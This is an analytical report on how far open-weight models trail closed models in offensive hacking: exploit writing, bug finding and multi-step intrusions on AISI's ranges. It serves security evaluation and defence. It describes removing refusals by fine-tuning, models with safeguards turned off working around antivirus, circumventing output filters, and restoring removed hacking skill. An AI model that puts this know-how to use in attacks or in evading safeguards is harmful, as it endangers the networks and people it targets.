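Even if the effect was real, it did little to limit what attackers could download, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already available and scored slightly higher on Moonshot's own test. The jump from K3's 33.3% is the more important result, and it is much too large to be due to chance.

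An independent ExploitBench run would show whether K3.1 Pro can also escape V8's sandbox, but no one has published one. AISI tested the model on simulated networks instead.

### The lag at each level

In July, the lag at ACE was still open-ended because no open-weight model was known to have achieved ACE on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 has since achieved it. The ranges in the table run from August 28, around when Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights, to September 17, when the weights were available.

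| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any engine primitive in V8 | February 5 (Opus 4.6) | by May 15 (GLM-5.1) | at most 3.3 months |
| Opus 4.6's success rate on ExploitGym | February 5 (Opus 4.6) | June 16 (GLM-5.2) | 4.3 months |
| GPT-5.4's success rate on ExploitGym | March (GPT-5.4) | August 28 to September 17 (GLM-5.3) | 4.9 to 6.6 months |
| ACE in V8 about as often as Mythos Preview | April 7 (Mythos Preview) | August 28 to September 17 (GLM-5.3) | 4.7 to 5.4 months |
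| Mythos Preview's success rate on ExploitGym | April 7 (Mythos Preview) | not reached by GLM-5.3 | more than 4.7 months |
| 78% on ExploitBench | June 9 (Mythos 5) | not reached by GLM-5.3 | more than 2.6 months |

The dates are right only if no untested model reached the same level earlier. This is especially uncertain for the two rows that begin with Opus 4.6, because few older closed models have been run on these tests. The 4.3-month gap does agree with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to be similar to that of Opus 4.6.

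K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may since have ended either of the last two lags, but neither model has a published score on these tests. Moonshot said in October that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, so by its own account there was still a lag of at least that long.

Open-weight models got this far sooner than Anthropic had expected. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 arrived in less than four months and comes close to that level on V8, though not on ExploitGym.

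At the level of Mythos Preview, open-weight models lag by roughly five months both in writing V8 exploits and in reproducing bugs on CyberGym. The gap differs more between the two stages when GLM-5.3 is compared with the best closed models of June. It scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym but almost 24 percentage points lower on ExploitBench. Part of this contrast arises because the top CyberGym scores are too close together to reveal much of a gap. But the ExploitBench result shows that an open-weight model can match the frontier at causing crashes and still be well behind at using them to take control.

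## Carrying an intrusion through many steps

An attacker who controls the thumbnail server has only reached the edge of the shop's network. Suppose a settings file on that server contains a password, which fails on the customer database but works on a machine that stores backups. The backup machine holds a key to a third machine, where an administrator's account can read the database. Each of these steps is easier than writing an exploit for V8, the browser engine in ExploitBench. The attacker mostly has to notice what is useful on each machine and try it in the right place.

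The hard part for a model is keeping this up for hours. It has to keep track of the machines and passwords it has found and where it has tried each password. A long attack produces far more text than a model can process at once, so the software around the model condenses the older parts of the record. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the longest attempts on AISI's range The Last Ones depend on this condensing. If the condensed record leaves out the password from the first machine, the model may never reach the third.

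The model also has to recover from failures. A login may fail because the password is wrong or because the model tried it on the wrong machine, and each needs a different response. A model that misreads the error may give up on a route that would have worked, or repeat the same failing command until it runs out of tokens.

### How small failure rates add up

The simplest way to think about a long attack is as a chain of n steps. Each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ends the attack:

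chance of completing the attack = p^n

The attack in The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete it about 19% of the time, compared with 52% for a model that succeeds at 98% of steps and 72% for one that succeeds at 99%. A test of single steps would barely distinguish the first two models, even though the second would finish the attack almost three times as often.

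The same assumptions give the average number of steps a model completes before its first failure:

average steps completed = p(1 − p^n) / (1 − p)

This comes to about 15 of the 32 steps at 95% and 23 at 98%.

In practice, one failure seldom ends the attack, because the model can try again. Suppose each try at a step succeeds 80% of the time. With one try per step, a model would complete all 32 steps less than once in 1,000 attacks. With three independent tries, its chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and it would complete 77% of its attacks. A model that makes frequent mistakes can therefore complete a long attack, if it detects them and has enough tokens left to fix them.

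Retrying helps much less if the attempts aren't independent. A model that doesn't know how to do a step will probably fail it every time, and one such step is enough to stop the attack, however reliable the model is at the other 31. The formula can also be too pessimistic, since a network may have several routes to the same machine.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets, separate sections of the network that an attacker has to cross between. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes an attack that involves exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out what a compiled program does. The model uses Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. AISI allows it 100 million tokens for the task,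 which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The table lists the results by date. The two middle columns, calculated with the formulas above, show how reliable a model would have to be at each step to reach its average, and how often a model that reliable would complete the attack.

| Model | Type | Average steps (of 32) | Implied success per step | Predicted complete attacks | Actual complete attacks |
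|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | closed | about 11 | 92% | 8% | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 16 | 95% | 22% | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April) | closed | 22 | 98% | 46% | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | open-weight | 11 | 92% | 8% | none reported |
| Kimi K3 (July) | open-weight | 17 | 96% | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models (as of July) | closed | 28.5 | 99% | 80% | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

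Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. It initially completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later put the figure at 3 in 10.

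AISI had one other range at the time, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The early version of Mythos Preview never completed it. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than on the industrial equipment, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. The stronger version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5. GLM-5.2 did better. AISI found that it reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It stalled at step 11, while Opus 4.6 went on for another five steps on average. GLM-5.2 was therefore as efficient as the other models early on, but something about the later steps, or the length of the session by then, stopped it.

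Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. Its one complete attack raises its average a little. The other nine attempts averaged just over 15 steps.

The leading US models would need to succeed at 99.3% of steps to average 28.5 steps, and K3 would need to succeed at 95.8% to average 17. These rates are only 3.5 percentage points apart, but K3 would be failing about six times as often per step.

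Every model in the table completed fewer attacks than the formula predicts. Each made only about ten attempts, so one model's shortfall is weak evidence on its own. A shortfall in every model is what one would expect if a few hard steps stop most attempts, rather than failures occurring at random along the way.

### CyScenarioBench and the Cyber Weapon Index

Irregular's CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks. To solve a scenario, a model has to work through an application's rules, several machines and the credentials that connect them, and recover from repeated setbacks. At the end of 2025, every model with a public result scored zero. Closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 later became the first open-weight model with a verified solve in Irregular's tests.

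GLM-5.2 often explored the target or completed an early exploit but never solved a scenario. K3 interpreted the output of its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches more consistently. On Irregular's shorter tasks, it also checked that each stage had worked before moving on.

If "early 2026" means January to March, the lag for a first solve, the lowest threshold the test allows, was four to seven months. Irregular found that the strongest closed models were still clearly better at turning partial progress into finished attacks, so K3's first solve doesn't mean it had caught up with them.

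The consulting firm Booz Allen published a different comparison, the Cyber Weapon Index, in September 2026. The firm told nine American and nine Chinese models to break into a live corporate network, and only Claude Mythos finished, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Each model controlled its own attacking machine and issued one command at a time, with no menu of tools or supporting software. Booz Allen (2026) scores each model on two dimensions and combines the scores into one measure of hacking ability.

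Only one of the 18 models finished, whereas at least five models, including Kimi K3, had completed The Last Ones by August. The index is also weaker evidence about the lag, because it sorts models by country rather than by whether their weights are public, and it compares them at one point in time. A bigger problem is that a cheap piece of software erased the ranking, according to The Next Web's headline, and an attacker would probably use such software. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) similarly argues that testing models in isolation understates the risk. The firm has an interest in that conclusion, since it sells cybersecurity services and the same report urges organisations to adopt AI agents faster for both attack and defence.

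If added software can close most of the gap between models, part of the lag on long attacks comes from missing software that attackers could write themselves. AISI gives its models the same simple setup. This makes the comparison fair, but weaker models may be left with problems that better software would solve.

### Stronger defences in December 2026

By the summer, The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best closed models. AISI has since made harder tests, with advice from the UK government's cybersecurity authority, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three of them.

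| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | starts inside the network; antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled, signed traffic | 3 of 10, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | starts outside without credentials; patched machines, accounts with fewer rights | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
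| Zero Energy | stronger controls and no planted route | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Doing Life represents a small company that has followed basic security advice. Its machines sign the messages they exchange, so an attacker can't easily alter the messages or impersonate another machine. Faisal reports that both models could attack such a network without help and work around the antivirus software.

Doing Life Advanced addresses a weakness of the earlier ranges by making the model break into the network instead of starting inside it. AISI made this possible by putting a vulnerable website on the network's edge, so the range doesn't test whether a model can break into a company that has left no such opening.

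Even the failed attempts on Doing Life got through most of the steps. K3.1 Pro's ten attempts reached step 20 on average, and three of them reached step 23, so the other seven averaged about 19. Mythos 5's eight failures averaged 18. Many of these failed attempts might have been enough for an attacker who wanted something from a machine in the middle of the network.

Both models therefore seem to have got stuck near the end. If a model had the same chance of success at every step, it would need about 99% per step to average 20 of 23, and would complete the attack roughly three times in four. But K3.1 Pro completed it only three times in ten. The last few steps must be much harder than the earlier ones, or the attempts were running out of tokens by then.

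Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 7% to 65%, and two in ten with 3% to 56%. The models' similar progress across all three cyber ranges is stronger evidence that they are comparable.

The two models used the same tools and setup, without internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it to customers. K3.1 Pro didn't refuse anything, so an attacker wouldn't need to modify it. Moonshot had removed some hacking-related data from the model's training set, but this evidently didn't stop it from carrying out whole attacks.

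Each attempt had a limit of 200 million tokens, twice the limit on The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro's successful attempts cost about $42 each, but an attacker also pays for the failed ones. If those cost the same, each compromised network would cost about $140 at the model's success rate on Doing Life and about $420 at its rate on Doing Life Advanced. The real figures are probably higher, because a stalled attempt can run until it reaches the token limit.

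### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route that AISI planted for the model to find, and a security review found no known way to compromise it.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models with their safeguards off. The table adds K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. The times and costs come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

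| Model | First release | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23, 2026 | 0 of 12 | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, close to the cost of one K3.1 Pro success on the much easier Doing Life ranges. A more reliable closed model can cost less per compromised network, even though open-weight models are often cheaper per token.

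In ten weeks, OpenAI went from a model that never solved Zero Energy to one that solved it every time. AISI had expected the range to challenge models for much longer. Besides running existing tools more reliably, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools when they needed to. AISI hadn't seen this behavior on its ranges before.

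K3.1 Pro may be able to solve Zero Energy occasionally, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 12 attempts 28% of the time. But chance can't explain the difference between zero and 12 out of 12.

It is less clear how well Zero Energy represents a well-defended company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model found and exploited serious vulnerabilities in various real-world systems but had no success against fully hardened targets. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration in connection with the test, so a mistake in setting up the range may have helped the models. Real networks contain mistakes too, and finding them is much of what an intruder does. Still, Zero Energy seems to be free only of known weaknesses.

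### How the lag has changed

These results give a lag at several levels, again counted from the closed model's first release to the publication of the open model's weights.

| Level | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 steps on The Last Ones | November 24, 2025 (Opus 4.5) | June 16 (GLM-5.2) | 6.7 months |
| 16 steps on The Last Ones | February 5 (Opus 4.6) | July 27 (Kimi K3) | 5.7 months |
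| First solve on CyScenarioBench | early 2026 | July 27 (Kimi K3) | about 4 to 7 months |
| Mythos 5's results on the Doing Life ranges | June 9 (Mythos 5) | November 4 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 4.9 months |
| Solving Zero Energy | September 3 (GPT-6 Astra) | not reached by December 8 | more than 3 months |

AISI says the gap has "broadly held", and this more cautious reading is probably right. The lag does appear to have shortened, from almost seven months for GLM-5.2 to a little under five for K3.1 Pro (or four and a half, counting to K3.1 Pro's launch).

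The 4.9-month figure may understate the lag because it compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 was only modestly better on hacking tests than Mythos Preview, which selected organisations had been using since April 7. If Mythos Preview would have done about as well on the Doing Life ranges, the lag at that level was 6.9 months and did not shorten. K3 had not reached Mythos Preview's average on The Last Ones by late July, so the lag at that level of skill was longer than three and a half months.

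The cyber ranges also changed between measurements, which could alter the measured lag even if the models stayed the same. For example, a model might trail by seven months on an undefended network and by five on one with antivirus, or the other way round.

The lag on Zero Energy has not yet ended. It may have started before September 3, because AISI had not yet tested closed models from most other developers on the range. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to reach today's frontier in 2027. That would make the lag 4 to 16 months, counting from September 3.

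### What the ranges leave out

Both Doing Life ranges contain planted routes, so the model can infer that a way through exists. An attacker on a real network may spend days on a route that leads nowhere. The new ranges also have no cloud services, where many companies now keep much of their data. But an attacker with many possible victims can try a hundred companies and pursue the weakest, so they don't have to attack a network as well defended as Doing Life.

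As on the older ranges, the most important omission is active defence. Apart from the antivirus software, no person or program tries to stop the attack, so a model can carry on after a hundred failed logins in a row.

This could affect the lag as well as the scores, because retries hide the difference between a careful model and a careless one. Suppose a model succeeds at each try with probability q, can retry as often as it likes, and has a chance d of being caught after each failed try. Being caught ends the attack. Then:

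chance of getting past a step = q / (q + (1 − q)d)

If nobody is watching (d = 0) and tokens are unlimited, a model that succeeds at 95% of its tries and one that succeeds at 80% both complete all 32 steps every time, so a range without alarms would score them equally. If defenders catch 10% of failed tries, the first model completes the attack 85% of the time and the second 45%.

If open-weight models make more failed attempts before reaching the same step, their lag looks shorter on the ranges than it would be against an alert defender. AISI's published averages don't show whether this happens, because they count the steps a model completes, not the alarms it would have raised.

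Frontier models also seem to be weak at avoiding detection. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%.

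## Why the lag differs between stages

GLM-5.3 matched Claude Mythos 5 at reproducing known bugs but not at exploiting them, and Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks. Open-weight models could catch up at one stage but not another for several reasons. Defenders need to know which apply, because some would make a lag last a long time, while others could let it close within weeks.

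Most of the evidence comes from comparing models that differ in size, training and software all at once, so it can suggest a cause but can't establish one. A few experiments vary far fewer factors at a time and deserve more weight.

### Cheap checks make up for lower skill

A crash is easy to confirm. An attacker can run a weak model on the thumbnail program hundreds of times, keep the photographs that crash it and ignore the rest. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

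chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20% of the time needs 11 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, while one that succeeds 1% of the time needs 230, about 21 times as many. The weaker model can still be cheaper, since an ExploitBench attempt with GLM-5.1 cost about a thirtieth as much as one with Mythos Preview.

Retrying helps much less in a long attack when the model can't reliably check its progress. Suppose an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It needs an average of 20 tries at single steps if it can check each step and retry the failures, but 1,024 complete attacks if it learns only at the end whether everything worked.

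Real intrusions give a model only partial feedback. A successful login shows progress immediately, but a model may get no sign that it has spent three hours on a machine that won't get it any further. On a live network, each failure may also alert somebody. Repeated attempts should therefore shorten the lag most for finding bugs, less for writing exploits, and least for intrusions.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues drew the same distinction in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), which tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. They extended a fitted curve to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought that many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code offline, but would probably deter one who had to stay unnoticed on a live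 system.

Where results are easy to check, repeated attempts turn a low success rate into a high one, but they don't help a model that can't do the task at all. GLM-5.1's repeated failures at V8's sandbox and GLM-5.3's many fruitless experiments on Windows suggest this limit. The mechanism is sound, but how much of the difference between stages it explains is unknown. Measuring that would require testing open-weight and closed models at every stage with the same range of attempt counts.

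### Practice on coding and security tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that hacking suits this method almost perfectly because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and checking an attack is far easier than inventing one. The essay attributes most of Mythos Preview's jump in hacking skill to this training rather than to a larger model.

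According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, however, Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

Claude Opus 5 offers a way to examine the disagreement. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on hacking tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two models with Mythos 5. In the first test in the table, OSS-Fuzz, a model searches about 830 targets in open-source software for a memory-corruption bug and then tries to exploit it.

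| What the test measures | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model at least caused a memory error | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where it took control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: attempts that produced a working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage attacks solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

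General improvement alone can evidently make a model much better at writing exploits. The number of complete V8 exploits rose from 2 with Opus 4.8 to 99 with Opus 5, without any deliberate security training. An open-weight model could make a similar jump just by getting better at programming.

Opus 5 is almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding bugs but well behind at exploiting them. One explanation would be that training on ordinary coding also improves bug finding, while exploits require something more. That could be model size rather than security training, since the public version of Mythos 5 costs twice as much as Opus 5, and Mythos 5 may be the larger model. The gap in bug finding could also be larger than the test shows, if the remaining OSS-Fuzz targets are too hard for both models.

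GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber make a better comparison. The second is a specialised model that OpenAI built on the first, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives scores on three tests. The last column shows how much the odds of success grew, a fairer measure than percentage points when scores on one test are close to the maximum.

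| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known bugs) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 32% |
| SEC-bench Pro (finding bugs in harder targets) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 35% |
| ExploitGym (writing exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 86% |

Specialisation helped exploit writing most, which is fairly strong evidence that extra training affects some stages more than others. However, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses less, which may account for some of the gain.

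For the next generation of models, the security vendor Penligent reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beats the general GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym. But according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Sol does better on ExploitBench within the standard 300 turns, and the gap narrows at 600. Specialised training can therefore improve one kind of exploit skill without improving another.

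Practice can also produce sudden gains, because a model needs some successes to learn from. A batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing at least one success if the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, and a 56% chance if it succeeds once in 20. A model may therefore learn almost nothing from exploit practice until better coding skill gives it a few early successes, and then improve quickly.

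Scores on hacking puzzles have jumped before, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025).

### What developers can copy from closed models

Developers can also save effort by distilling a stronger model. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned general knowledge, programming and agent tasks from Claude's outputs but seen few exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. This would leave a model furthest behind at writing exploits, and would explain why K3 came close to the leading closed models on general tests but never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench.

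This is a hypothesis. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, but the accusation doesn't show how much K3 learned that way. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out, and suspended it within days. If K3 learned much of its general skill from Claude, older Claude models probably supplied a good part of it.

The filters do make exploits scarce in the outputs that outsiders can collect. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced security work, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers to defenders, responded to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The filters also vary by stage. Any customer can use Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, but Anthropic blocks it from searching compiled programs, testing a network's defences by attacking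 it, and writing exploits.

Another possible reason for K3's weak exploit scores is that it is worse at the hardest problems of every kind, and ordinary benchmarks are too easy to show this. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 is also far behind in mathematics, which hacking filters can't explain. Closed developers may also have given their models more practice at exploits.

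GLM-5.3 is another reason for doubt. It got past V8's sandbox within weeks of K3's assessment, while the filters were still in place. Z.ai must have either got around the filters or found another way to teach the model to write exploits.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one open-weight model on a closed model's outputs, including exploit work for only one copy. If The Decoder is right, the copies should differ much more in their skill at exploit work than at finding bugs. Opus 5's filters also allow a rougher test. If copying matters, open-weight models trained since July 2026 should improve faster at searching source code than at searching compiled programs.

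### Removing security data before release

Moonshot found that the model's hacking skill rose steadily with more training. Maier reports that the company traced the skill to security-related data used midway through training and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that followed. For the open-weight release of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

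The model version without the two kinds of data scored 9.5 percentage points lower on Moonshot's exploit test. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because the two versions differ mainly in their data. But if the test has only 21 tasks, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 30 points to a gain of about 11. Moonshot removed both kinds of data together, so it's unclear which one mattered.

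K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3 even without the security data, so most of the improvement came from something else, probably general practice at coding and long tasks. The model may also have learned about exploits in the earliest stage of training, which Maier doesn't mention when describing the cuts.

OpenAI got a similar result with biology. It roughly halved the amount of some biology data in gpt-oss's early training, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such cut.

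Moonshot's comparison also covers only exploits. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges after the removal, but without results from before it, nobody can tell whether the removal made the model worse at intrusions.

Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro can try to train the missing skill back in. Wallace and colleagues' study of gpt-oss is the best earlier case, because they tried to make that model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. A short round of training brought the refusal rate for unsafe requests close to zero without making the model less capable.

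Improving the model's hacking skill was much harder. The researchers gave it a terminal and web access and trained it by reinforcement learning on 264 hacking puzzles. Its score on harder puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. They also trained it on a stronger model's successful solutions, and had it choose the best of several possible next actions. Neither method added more than four percentage points. Every version scored zero on five simulated networks unless it received hints.

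Most failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools, and abandoned working approaches too soon. Training on more security puzzles was unlikely to fix these problems, especially since OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on general agent tasks.

K3.1 Pro's missing skill may be easier to restore than the gpt-oss study suggests. The model trained in that study was much smaller, and none of its training puzzles involved a real zero-day. Its main weakness was handling long tasks, which K3.1 Pro already does well. GPT-5.5-Cyber shows that further training can raise the exploit skill of a model that is already strong.

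A capable group could therefore probably restore much of what Moonshot removed, but it would first have to build or collect suitable tasks and graders. Training K3.1 Pro on exploit tasks and then testing it on new ones would show whether this is true.

### Losing the thread in long tasks

Losing track of what has and hasn't worked should hurt a model most in intrusions, but it should also hurt in difficult exploits and large searches.

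The best evidence comes from changing the software around a model but not the model itself. In *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides exploit writing into stages, runs several attempts in parallel, and keeps shared notes on what has worked and failed. GLM-5.2 solved 33 of 40 Cybench hacking puzzles with the test's standard software, 35 with a general coding tool, and 39 with the new system. Each setup had eight hours per puzzle.

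The gain on ExploitGym was much larger. GLM-5.2 solved 79 tasks with the new system, up from 39 in the published run, and GLM-5.3 solved 157, up from 130. The published runs covered the whole test, but the new system attempted only 225 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 485 with GLM-5.3, so the true gains may be larger.

This is causal evidence that software can make an open-weight model better at writing exploits. It doesn't show that poor memory was the main problem, because the system also supplied expert knowledge, ran agents in parallel and had eight hours per task instead of six. The open-weight model still trailed the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison, which solved 293 tasks with six hours per task and no such help.

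For intrusions, the evidence is only suggestive, because AISI can't tell whether a stalled model lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. But after testing Kimi K3, Irregular concluded that the remaining gap seemed to be less in basic security knowledge than in the ability to work reliably and efficiently over a long operation.

Opus 5's results on easier networks support Irregular's view. The model completed The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it comparable to Mythos 5 there, despite its lack of security training. But it trailed Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, so general skill may not be enough for harder operations.

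Evaluators could distinguish between the two explanations by restarting a stalled model at the same step with an empty memory and a short, accurate summary of what it had found. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled at step 11 of The Last Ones. If it passed that step after a restart, the length of the session probably caused the stall; otherwise, the model probably lacked the skill.

### Which lags could close suddenly

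The lag in exploit writing is the most likely to shrink suddenly. A grader can check a finished exploit automatically, and both general and specialised training have produced large gains. A developer can also improve exploit writing without a new base model, as Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3.

Better software could shorten the lags in exploit writing and intrusion just as abruptly, since once it is published, anyone can combine it with a model they have already downloaded. It can also work with closed models, though, so the lags shrink only if it improves open-weight models more.

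Filters and data removal are fragile ways to preserve a lag. Filters slow a developer down only while it relies on copying. Removing security data works only if every leading open-weight developer does it, because an attacker can choose the model with the most security skill.

Lags should last longer where success is hard to check or practice is expensive. There is no signal like a crash to confirm that a suspected bug is harmless, so people must judge many cases before a model can be trained to reject false alarms. Practising long intrusions requires realistic networks and hours of computing per attempt, and practising evasion also requires defenders who respond. If the largest closed models owe part of their advantage to size, open-weight developers will also need bigger base models to catch up, and these take much longer to produce than another round of training on an existing model.

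## Which stage limits attackers

A long lag in exploit writing protects the shop only from attackers who need a new exploit. Someone who buys an employee's password can skip the first three stages and start with the intrusion. Each set of stages that takes an attacker from having no access to reaching the data is a route, and which stage limits attackers depends on the routes open to them.

### Routes and their opening dates

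A route opens when the last of its stages becomes available:

opening date of a route = latest date among the stages it needs

Attackers can choose between routes, so as a group they wait only for the earliest one:

date attackers can start = earliest opening date among all routes

The limiting stage is the last one that open-weight models become able to do on the attack route they can complete first. In a hypothetical timeline, these models can find bugs by month 3, do triage by month 4, carry out intrusions by month 7 and write memory-corruption exploits by month 12.

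| Route | Stages the model has to supply | Opens in month |
|---|---|---|
| New memory-corruption bug | finding, triage, exploit, intrusion | 12 |
| New bug, with an exploit written by a person | finding, triage, intrusion | 7 |
| Published exploit for an N-day | intrusion | 7 |
| Stolen password | intrusion | 7 |

Intrusion is the limiting stage for attackers as a group because it sets the earliest date they can start, month 7. Exploit writing delays only the route in the top row, by five months. If a new model brought exploit writing forward to month 9, that route would open three months sooner, but the earliest date would still be month 7. Better bug finding would not open any route sooner. If the model brought intrusion forward to month 5, the other three routes would all open that month.

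Comparing lags instead of dates can misidentify the last stage that open-weight models reach, because closed models didn't reach every stage at the same time. Suppose closed models could carry out intrusions in month 1 and write exploits in month 8, and open-weight models trailed by six months on intrusion and four on exploit writing. Open-weight models would then reach intrusion in month 7 and exploit writing in month 12, even though intrusion has the longer lag.

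By the measured dates, the limiting stage depends on the target. An attacker can use a different model for each stage, so the limiting stage is the one that open-weight models reach last. Kimi K3, which completed one attack in ten on a weakly defended network, was probably available from July 27. GLM-5.3, which exploits V8 about as often as Mythos Preview, became available between August 28 and September 17. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which can sometimes get through a network with antivirus software and stronger logins, came later, by November 4.

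Against a weakly defended network, exploit writing was the last capability open-weight models reached, and the stolen-password route became usable one to two months before the route through a new V8 bug. Against the better-defended network, intrusion came last, so both routes became usable at the same time, in November, and exploit writing caused no delay. Neither route was usable by early December against a network like AISI's Zero Energy. Triage has no measured date, but attackers can often replace it with trial and error.

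These dates are rough because they treat a stage as either available or not, when the models succeeded in only about 10% to 30% of attempts. They also differ between attackers. Someone who can write exploits doesn't need a model for that stage, and attackers who can trick a closed model into helping don't have to wait for an open-weight one. Skilled people could carry out whole attacks long before any of these models existed, so the dates mark changes in how many people can attack and how cheaply.

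### How intruders get in

Two large collections of real cases show which routes attackers were using before the strongest models arrived. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from October 2024 to November 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025. The reports sort cases differently, so the rows match only roughly.

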